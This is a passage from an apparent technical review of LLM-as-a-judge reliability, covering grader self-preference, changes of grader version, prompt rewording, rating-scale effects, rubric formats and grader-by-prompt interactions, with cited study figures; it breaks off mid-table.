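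Each model then compared its own answer with an equal one from another model, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They also gave it equal pairs from two other models, named one answer as the target and counted how often it chose the target both times. The self-preference score is the first rate minus the second. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. It chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%.

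Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three had scores near zero. The results for seven models mean little, because those models could not reliably pick the better of two answers even when the two differed by at least 2.5 points. Of the other 13, six clearly favored their own answers, four clearly favored other models' answers and three were roughly neutral.

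Yang and colleagues' data mainly suggest that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its self-preference. They write that stronger models often have more self-preference, but they found no clear relationship between it and the quality of a model's answers. A new calculation from their published figures gives a correlation of about 0.17 between self-preference and accuracy on the easy pairs, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 models. So a team cannot assume that a more capable grader will be either more or less fair to competing models.

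The method has two weaknesses. First, it counts answers as equal in quality when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate them as equal, so if both undervalue a model's answers, that model will seem to overrate itself. Second, the baseline seems to correct for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the grader gives the same verdict in both orders. It therefore accounts for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for the grader's general preferences. A grader that prefers long answers and also writes them would still have a positive score, even if it had no special preference for its own work. This second weakness hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the grader favors its own answers either way.

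### Self-preference or uncertainty?

Another explanation is that graders choose their own bad answers because they can't tell which answer is better. A model that fails a math problem may also struggle to recognize the correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets. In cases where the grader's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they measured the probability that the grader chose its own. Then they replaced the grader's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured the probability that the grader chose the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

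On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. After the correction for this uncertainty, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some clear self-preference remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer with a probability of 43.5%, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

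The correction also changes a finding about model size. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found that the larger ones had less self-preference. It compared each grader's scores with "gold" judgments from a panel of other models. Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed the released answers and preference data. Their AlpacaEval results for six of the Qwen2.5 models are below.

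| Size of Qwen2.5 grader | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest graders chose almost at random, regardless of who had written the worse answer. Larger graders made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favored their own answers. The two studies therefore don't really conflict, because the total error in favor of a grader's own answers fell with size, while the part specific to its own answers grew. This pattern comes from one model family on one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

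*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, compares each grader's ranking of its own answer with outside graders' rankings of the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside graders did, even after adjustments for the order of the answers and for how generously each grader scored. This result is more consistent than that of Yang and colleagues, but it depends on which outside graders are used. If they share a bias against one model's style, that model will again seem to overrate itself.

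Hiding the names of the models probably does little to reduce self-preference, because a grader can favor a familiar style without seeing a name. In the medical study, self-preference fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed who had written each answer.

A grader that isn't on the leaderboard can't favor its own answers, but it may still favor models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family preference with graders that never score their own answers. It also records the probability the grader assigns to each answer's wording, to test whether familiarity explains the preference. Yang and colleagues could not fully separate self-preference from family preference in their 20 models, so some of what they measured may be family preference.

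### Newer versions of the same grader

Teams often replace a grader with its successor, sometimes because they have no choice. During Sunkavalli's audit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the study before it could score the English essays. In all five of the audit's comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same developer, the two models' average scores on the same Portuguese essays differed by more than chance would explain.

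| Older grader | Newer grader | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

These changes are the closest equivalent to drift in human raters, but they happen all at once. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams would lower a school's average score by 133 points even if the students' writing had not changed. The direction is hard to predict, since one Sonnet update made the grader more lenient and the next made it much stricter. Sunkavalli used all the models through Amazon's cloud service, so some of the change could come from the software that runs them.

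Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, rising in two and falling in two. Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement stays the same.

A newer grader also isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Using three sets of answer pairs with known preferences, they ran 18 tests of whether one step up in size or version improved accuracy. Only two showed a reliable gain, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

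None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy on the pairs by more than 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, another set of pairs, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% compared with 77.9%), a difference well within the margin of error. No grader was best on all four datasets, so a team should test a replacement on answers similar to its own.

Two versions of a grader can have similar accuracy and still grade differently. If two graders each choose correctly on 85% of pairs but make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 30% of the pairs. A MiniMax update could also shift scores on a scale from 1 to 10, as the updates in Sunkavalli's audit did, without changing pairwise accuracy.

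The more accurate graders were less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers in each LLMBar pair, Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had the 14.7% rate.

### Published scores under two graders

Developers rarely publish results from both an old and a new grader, but OpenAI did so when it released GPT-4.1 in 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* includes scores on MultiChallenge, a Scale AI benchmark that tests whether models correctly use information from earlier in a conversation. The table below shows the results as graded by the benchmark's default grader and by OpenAI's o3-mini.

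| Evaluated model | Default grader | o3-mini as grader | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 44.9% | 52.9% | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% | +6.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.9% | 50.2% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8% | 42.2% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% | +16.1 |

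If both graders scored the same answers, changing the grader raised the average score by about 9 points. That increase is larger than GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.1 mini under either grader. Only two of the 28 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking: GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, which ended up 0.1 points apart, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

Changing the grader also changed the gaps between models. The 10.5-point lead over GPT-4o that OpenAI highlighted in its GPT-4.1 announcement came from the default grader. With o3-mini as the grader, the lead was 6.3 points. This meant o3-mini also graded its own answers, but there is little sign that it favored them. Its score rose by 10.3 points, compared with an average of 8.9 for the other models, and two of those models gained more.

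Even multiple-choice scores can depend on how the answers are read. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI used a model instead of a fixed search pattern to extract the chosen option from each response. This changed GPT-4.1's score by less than 1% but raised GPT-4o's from about 46% to 54%, so the gap between the two models changed by around eight points.

The MultiChallenge comparison came from a model developer, but DeepResearch Bench's own maintainers changed its grader in May 2026. The benchmark tests AI agents on 100 research tasks. Google had announced that it would retire the existing grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in June. The maintainers compared three possible replacements with human judgments of 200 reports and chose GPT-5.5. Its overall agreement with people was 71.8%, while the human raters agreed with each other 68.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70.6% and Claude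 Opus 4.7 reached 70.1%.

The maintainers put the old and new scores on separate leaderboards so that each ranking would use only one grader. They planned to rescore the results from the benchmark's original paper by June 1. Teams with other entries would have to ask for a place on the new leaderboard and resubmit. The announcement does not include rescored results or an agreement figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show how much scores changed or whether the new grader is closer to human judgment than the old one. The same release changed how the software cleans very long reports before grading, so any difference between an agent's old and new scores could come from the cleaning as well as the grader.

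## Rewording the grading instructions while the grader stays fixed

The same grader can give different scores when its instructions change. How to interpret the difference depends on whether the new instructions only reword the old ones or require a different judgment.

Suppose a researcher prompts a grader to rate an answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researcher could rephrase the instruction, reorder the criteria, translate the prompt or ask for a score from 0 to 100 instead. None of these edits changes what counts as a helpful answer, so a reliable grader should give equivalent scores, and any departure from that is measurement error.

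Other edits change the standard for a good answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are fully correct, 20 are half right and 20 are wrong. The evaluated model scores 60% if half-right answers fail, 70% if they earn half credit and 80% if they pass. A grader could follow all three instructions perfectly, so the 20-point range would not show that it is unreliable. A stricter rubric, a new definition of harm or a higher threshold for calling an answer misaligned may also change what the evaluation measures. The right version depends on what the score is for, so testing the grader cannot identify it.

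It is sometimes unclear whether an edit only rewords the instructions or also changes their meaning. One practical check is to imagine two careful people, each with one version of the instructions, and ask whether they should give the same grades. Some prompts that researchers describe as equivalent don't clearly pass this check.

### Verdicts that change by themselves

A grader's verdict can also vary from run to run under the same instructions, so a change of wording matters only if its effect is larger than this variation.

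Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the noise floor for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The test used 29 questions in 10 categories, each with two good answers of similar quality. Each grader compared each pair of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and could choose either answer or a tie. The flip rate for a question is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

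flip rate = 1 − (verdicts for the most common outcome / all verdicts)

If one answer wins 43 of 50 comparisons, for example, the flip rate is 14%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across both graders, but the flips were concentrated in a few questions. The median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% with each grader.

A team that runs an old prompt once and a new prompt once should expect more disagreement than 13.6%, because either run can produce the less common verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and a question's flip rate is 14%, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. Applying this formula to Yagubyan's published rates for each question gives an average of about 18%. So a new wording that changes 18% of single verdicts on questions like these may have had no effect.

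Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the order, rather than chance, may have caused some of the flips. The answers were also closely matched, and the noise floor should be lower when one answer is clearly better. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

This kind of noise matters much less for averages. When the same graders scored single answers from 1 to 10, repeated scores for an answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Averaging over 100 questions reduces that to about 0.06. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a consistently harsher wording or of a grader's offset.

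### Two prompts for the same comparison

Yagubyan also compared two prompts on 10 of the questions, with 20 runs per prompt for each grader. The most common verdict differed between the prompts on two of the 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

This 25% figure is very uncertain. Even if the 20 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%, and the cases are not fully independent because both graders saw the same 10 questions. Yagubyan also did not compare two batches of runs with the same prompt, which would have shown how often the most common verdict changes by chance. A rough calculation from the flip rates on all 29 questions suggests that it would change in about 7% of such comparisons, or one or two cases in 20. Chance probably explains some of the five changes, but not all.

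The two prompts also differ in more than wording. One lists four criteria: overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness. The other has the grader think step by step and choose the answer that "better satisfies the user request". A careful person might judge a correct but unhelpful answer differently under the two prompts, and reasoning before a verdict can itself change the verdict. The result is good evidence that swapping one ordinary prompt for another can affect grading, but weaker evidence that graders are sensitive to wording alone.

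### Thirteen rating scales

Changing the rating scale is a cleaner test because the researcher can leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then grade its own answers on 13 different scales. They prompted it to give a single number between the scale's minimum and maximum, based on correctness, completeness and quality, without describing what any particular number meant.

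The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100:

converted score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

If the scale made no difference, the converted scores would be the same across scales. The table below shows eight of the 13 scales on three of the benchmarks: MATH-500 (math problems), Arena-Hard, and IFEval (tests of whether a model follows explicit instructions). The last column compares each answer's converted score with its score on the 0 to 5 scale.

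| Scale | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Arena-Hard answers that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | (reference) |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 4.8% |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 5.0% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 89.1 | 94.9 | 82.3 | 7.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 23.4% |
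| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 28.8% |

On Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 89.9 on the 0.74–1.48 scale, and 88.3 on the 0.3–0.7 scale. Across all six benchmarks and the 12 other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain the largest changes. The grader ran at a temperature of zero, and only 4.8% of the Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed to 0 to 1. That figure includes any noise and is far below 28.8%.

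### Why unusual endpoints lower the score

On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of the answers the maximum score. On some unusual scales, its most common score was slightly below the maximum. Kim and colleagues' clearest example was a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, where the grader gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0. It may have treated 7 as a natural top mark, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90.

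Such gaps matter more on narrow scales. When scores are converted to a 0 to 100 range, a score 0.2 below the maximum loses 20 points if the original scale was one unit wide, but only 0.2 points if it already ran from 0 to 100. When the researchers kept the minimum at 0.74 and raised the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 100 scale fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

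The worst results came from narrow scales on which the number the grader gave most often was well below the maximum. Decimal endpoints alone don't cause the problem. The scale from −3.7 to 8.9 is wide and gave fairly ordinary results. The scale from 1.3 to 2.04 is narrow, but the grader mostly gave scores at or near 2.04, and even a 2.0 converts to about 95.

The same mechanism probably explains the drop on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, although the evidence is less direct. On four of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to about 34% of answers, far less often than on the 0 to 5 scale. A score of 1.4 looks close to full marks, but it loses 11 points in the conversion.

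Common scales avoid most of this. They end at round numbers that the grader readily uses for an excellent answer, and most are wide enough that a small shortfall lowers the score only slightly. On MATH-500, the averages for the 0 to 1, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 scales were within about two points of each other.

The scales are not interchangeable, though. On Arena-Hard, the average was 4.1 points lower on the ordinary 0 to 100 scale than on the 0 to 5 scale, a difference more than half as large as the drop on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale. Rounding may be one reason, because a grader that uses whole numbers has to give a very good but imperfect answer either 4 or 5 out of 5, which convert to 80 and 100. But rounding can't fully explain the differences, since the average was 97.6 on the −5 to 5 scale and 93.3 on the 0 to 10 scale, and both scales have the same number of whole numbers.

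### Defining the endpoints

The prompt in this experiment did not define the numbers. Kim and colleagues also tried telling the grader to use the maximum for a perfect answer, the minimum for a completely wrong one and the numbers between them for partly correct answers. On MATH-500, 64.8% of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale had differed by more than 10 points from the 0 to 5 scores, and the new instructions reduced this share to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "perfect" has a clearer meaning for a math solution than for an open-ended reply. Giving the grader a list of permitted scores helped less on both benchmarks.

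This instruction adds to the meaning of the original prompt by telling the grader when to give full marks. Some of the measured sensitivity therefore comes from vague instructions. A rubric that describes each score level would probably reduce this sensitivity, but the researchers did not test one.

Translating the grading instructions increased the effect of changing the scale. Switching from a 0 to 5 scale to a 0.74 to 1.48 scale in the same language moved 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores by more than 10 points with the original instructions, 53.8% with Korean instructions and 63.8% with Chinese instructions. The graded answers were the same English ones throughout. These figures don't measure how much translation alone changes the scores.

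Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 affected other graders to very different degrees. On answers to science and math questions, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 22.7% of GPT-5-mini's and 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A scale that works well with one grader may therefore not work with its replacement.

### The same ranking on every scale

Changing the grading scale may change models' scores without changing their ranking. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models' answers to MATH-500 and Arena-Hard on six of the scales, and the order of the models never changed. On Arena-Hard, the 0.74 to 1.48 scale lowered the eight scores by an average of 9.8 points, most of which was a shift common to all the models.

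The scale did change the gaps between models. GPT-5-mini, in first place, lost 7.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, in last place, lost 12.3. The closest pair on Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B, were 1.3 to 4.4 points apart, depending on the scale. Models half a point apart could plausibly have swapped places.

### Which common scale agrees best with people

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared only the three common scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, but added human ratings. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

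The agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The average distance between the two scores varied only from 11.1% to 12.2% of the scale. The best scale also depended on the task, since agreement on the MT-Bench items was highest on the 0 to 10 scale. These differences are too small, and the sample too limited, to justify changing an established scale.

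Individual models were less consistent. On the full benchmarks, the researchers compared each model's scores across the three scales. The average agreement was 0.95 for ToxiGen, a set of statements to rate for toxicity, but 0.74 for MT-Bench. Agreement on MT-Bench ranged from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Two things other than the scale could have lowered the MT-Bench result. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even on a single scale. Intraclass correlations also tend to be lower when the answers are similar in quality, because the same amount of noise then makes up a larger share of the variation.

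### Five ways to present a rubric

Many teams try to improve a grader by making its rubric more detailed or splitting it into parts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, tested whether this brings the scores closer to those of human experts. They compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the original rubric and gives one score.
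- **Rewritten rubric:** a language model first expands the rubric with more specific rules, examples and edge cases.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each required item in a separate request, and the software adds up the results.
- **Weighted sub-criteria:** a language model divides the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- **Automated prompt search:** a program called DSPy tries different prompts and keeps the one with the smallest error on artificial examples.

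The study used five graders and four benchmarks, and tested four of the five methods on each benchmark. The table below shows the results for GPT-4.1. Each number is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | List of items | Weighted sub-criteria | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
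| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.134 | 0.131 | – | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.098 | 0.436 | – | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ (biology questions) | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | – | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA (AI agents ordering DNA) | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | – | 0.188 |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark, and tied for the lowest in one more. Many of the differences were small. On the student essays, for example, GPT-4.1 did about equally well with three of the four methods. But on HarmBench, the rewritten rubric more than quadrupled GPT-4.1's error.

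On HarmBench, four of the five graders had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten rubric, although their errors with the original rubric ranged from 0.098 to 0.146. Random confusion would be unlikely to produce such close agreement. More plausibly, the new rubric pushed all four towards the same wrong scores, as a change of standard would.

A rewrite meant to clarify a rubric can thus replace its standard. This also favors the single rubric in the comparison, because the human experts on the essay and biology benchmarks had used the original rubrics, and a grader given the same text was more likely to apply the same standard.

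The list of items is the main exception to the claim in the report's title. On BioTAQ, where a question could have up to 22 required items, the list reduced the error of all three smaller graders, but the two larger graders, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did slightly worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Most of these differences are uncertain because BioTAQ has only 48 answers. Dev and colleagues also did not test reasoning models. Their results support starting with the original rubric and adding complexity only if it improves agreement with experts on the task.

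### Whether graders follow the rubric

Changing a rubric is useful only if the grader's verdict depends on it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard with a rubric of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The grader, in a single response, compared two answers on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict.

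The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the overall verdict from the five criterion scores:

overall verdict = constant + (weight 1 × correctness) + … + (weight 5 × style) + unexplained part

If a grader always combined its criterion scores in the same way, the unexplained part would be close to zero. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula with squared terms and interactions between criteria. The shares of variance that remained unexplained were:

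| Grader | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

These figures probably overstate how often the graders ignored the rubric. The researchers told the graders to decide how much each criterion mattered for the particular question. A grader might therefore give correctness more weight for a coding question and style more weight for a poem, which a formula with one fixed set of weights can't capture. The researchers also counted unreadable judgments as ties. In the two settings without reasoning, 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores were unreadable, compared with less than 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini in the one where it was tested.

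The differences between graders are still hard to attribute to the freedom to choose weights, since all of the graders had it. The criterion scores were also less distinct than the rubric implied, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This resembles the halo effect in human raters. Adding a criterion to such a rubric may add little information.

A team can make the total follow the rubric by collecting a score for each criterion and combining the scores with fixed weights. That makes the total easier to explain, but not necessarily more accurate. The weighted sub-criteria in the RAND report, which worked this way, had a higher error than the single rubric in all 10 combinations where the researchers tested both. When Feuer and colleagues asked about each criterion separately, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the evaluated models stayed largely the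 same.

### Scores that move while agreement with people holds

A small change to a prompt can alter many scores without much changing how closely the grader matches human ratings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Who Judges the Judge?* while testing a system that predicts which graders will be reliable for a particular text. They had ten language models rate how completely a summary covered its source, on a scale from 1 to 5, then repeated the ratings with a prompt that omitted the list of valid scores.

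On average, rewording the prompt changed about 30% of the scores by one point. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only grader with detailed results, it usually didn't affect whether a score matched the human one. On 439 of 495 summaries (88.7%), the scores from the old and new prompts either both matched the human score or both missed it.

Since some of those 56 changes may have been for the better and others for the worse, the overall match rate could have changed by anywhere from zero to 11.3 percentage points. The 30% figure also includes any run-to-run noise, so the new wording may have caused only part of it.

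Matching is also a coarse measure because it ignores the size of a miss. If a person gave a summary 5 and the grader's score fell from 3 to 2, both grader scores would count as misses, although the second is further off. A prompt could therefore make a grader harsher without greatly changing how often it matches people. If half of the one-point changes were upward and half downward, the average would stay the same. If all of them were downward, it would fall by 0.3 points on the five-point scale, enough to push a model below a pass mark or erase its narrow lead over a model scored with the old prompt.

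## Varying the grader and the instructions together

An experiment that changes only the grader, or only the instructions, cannot show whether the effect of one depends on the other. If a longer prompt lowers every grader's average score by half a point, a team could measure that effect with one grader and expect it with any other. But if the prompt lowers one grader's average by a full point and leaves another's unchanged, no single number describes its effect. Measuring this grader-by-instruction interaction requires a crossed design, in which every grader scores the same answers under every set of instructions.

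The equation for a score then has more terms:

score = overall mean + model + grader + instructions + grader-by-instruction + model-specific terms + noise

The grader-by-instruction term, like the grader main effect, cancels out of comparisons between models scored with the same grader and instructions. Apart from noise, only the model-specific terms can then change the models' ranking. These terms arise when a grader, a prompt or a combination of the two shifts some models' scores more than others'. Two large experiments from October 2026 measured the grader-by-instruction term, but neither measured the model-specific terms.

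### Sixty ways to mark the same answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff used 10 reasoning models as graders. In one task, the graders marked 600 answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro as right or wrong. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions on many subjects, and each grader saw the verified solutions.

The researchers tested every combination of the 10 graders, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction. The short prompt added guidance and four examples, and the long prompt had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

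Average accuracy was 96.5%, and even the worst design reached 92.7%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, and average accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8% across the three prompts. However, the mix of errors differed between prompts. With the base prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the graders passed, and the rest were right answers that they failed. With the long prompt, only 52.4% were wrong answers that the graders passed.

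Vaugrante and Hagendorff call this share "leniency", but "wrong-pass share" is a clearer name because the measure ignores how many errors a grader makes. A grader that makes two mistakes in 600 verdicts, both in the evaluated model's favor, has a "leniency" of 100% even though it barely changes the score.

Each prompt produced about 12,000 verdicts. According to the published error counts, the graders using the base prompt passed about 330 wrong answers and failed about 76 right ones, which made the pass rate 2.1 percentage points too high. With the long prompt, they passed about 249 wrong answers and failed about 226 right ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The 28.9-point fall in the wrong-pass share therefore lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only about 1.9 points.

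The same calculation for the graders gives a range of about 6.4 points, from GPT-5.6 Terra, the strictest, to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient. Much of this range comes from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may have favored answers from another Google model. Pairs of graders differed by 2.1 points on average, compared with 1.3 for pairs of prompts. Without Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average difference between graders falls to 1.4 points, about the same as for prompts.

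### A stricter prompt for some graders

Switching from the base prompt to the long one lowered the pass rate with all 10 graders, but by very different amounts. The table below shows five of the graders. The last column is the share of verdicts that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong.

| Grader | Accuracy, base and long prompt | Wrong-pass share, base and long prompt | Change in pass rate, in points |
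|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.4%, 93.5% | 71.0%, 28.2% | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.1%, 93.7% | 82.6%, 28.9% | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.8%, 97.0% | 81.6%, 50.0% | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.7%, 94.7% | 97.4%, 96.8% | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.2%, 96.7% | 73.9%, 75.0% | −0.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most accurate of the 10 graders with the base prompt and the second least accurate with the long prompt. A team that chose it for its accuracy with the base prompt and then wrote a more detailed rubric would have lost that advantage.

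The long prompt also seems to set a different standard. It tells the grader to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail any response with a critical error. An answer that reaches the right number through a faulty step should therefore fail under the long prompt, but a grader with a minimal instruction might reasonably pass it. Kishore would count such a prompt as a different measuring instrument. Some of the "errors" with the long prompt may be cases where the grader followed its instructions.

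The results on 124 near-agreement items, where at least 90% of the designs but not all gave the same verdict, are consistent with this. Errors on these items rose from 47 with the base prompt to 159 with the long one. In about 139 of the 159, the grader rejected an answer that nearly all the designs accepted. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro made about 80 of those rejections, although each had made only one error on these items with the base prompt.

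The graders also differed most on these items, where the wrong-pass share was 0% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b, and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But GPT-5.5 made five errors in about 744 verdicts and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 27, so this 100-point gap corresponds to a difference of a few points in the pass rate. Changing the prompt on these items moved the wrong-pass share by an average of 43.3 points, slightly more than the 38.4 points from changing the grader.

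The grader mattered most on 47 ambiguous items, where fewer than 90% of the designs agreed. Two designs that differed only in the grader gave opposite verdicts on 36.5% of these items. Changing the prompt reversed 17.5% of the verdicts, and changing the reasoning effort reversed 13.5%. Reasoning effort had no significant effect, so the 13.5% may be mostly chance variation. The prompt's effect on these items could therefore be quite small, since its figure is only 4 percentage points higher.

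### When the graders help write the answer key

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that graders are broadly reliable whatever their design, because all 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, accuracy stayed high with short prompts and low reasoning effort, and the graders' ratings in a separate task were close to human ones. They therefore recommend using minimal prompts and cheaper models, and checking the direction of the errors.

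The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels come partly from the graders themselves. The researchers counted a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the designs gave it, and settled only the 47 ambiguous items by hand. Every grader is therefore right by definition on the 429 unanimous items, and the designs are right at least 90% of the time on the near-agreement items. Average accuracy could not have fallen below about 90%, even if every design had been wrong on every ambiguous item. Average accuracy on the ambiguous items alone was 64.4%.

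The graders may still have been right about most answers, because they had the verified solution, and comparing an answer with a solution is much easier than solving the problem. But if nearly all the graders made the same mistake, it would count as a correct verdict. This problem doesn't affect the differences in pass rate between graders and prompts, which depend only on how many of the same 600 answers each design passed.

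In the rating task, the same 10 graders rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and the researchers compared the results with independent labels, the average human ratings. They crossed the graders with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). After all ratings were converted to the 1 to 7 scale, the average rating from each combination differed from the human average by a mean of 0.11 points, and only 7% of combinations were off by more than 0.3 points. On toxicity, the graders' average gap was 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective API and 1.03 for Detoxify, two widely used classifiers.

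These results are stronger evidence of reliability than the accuracy figure is. They also complicate the paper's claim that the grader is the main source of variation. The table below shows how many points the average gap from the human ratings changed when the researchers changed one choice and kept the others fixed.

| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
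| Grader | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
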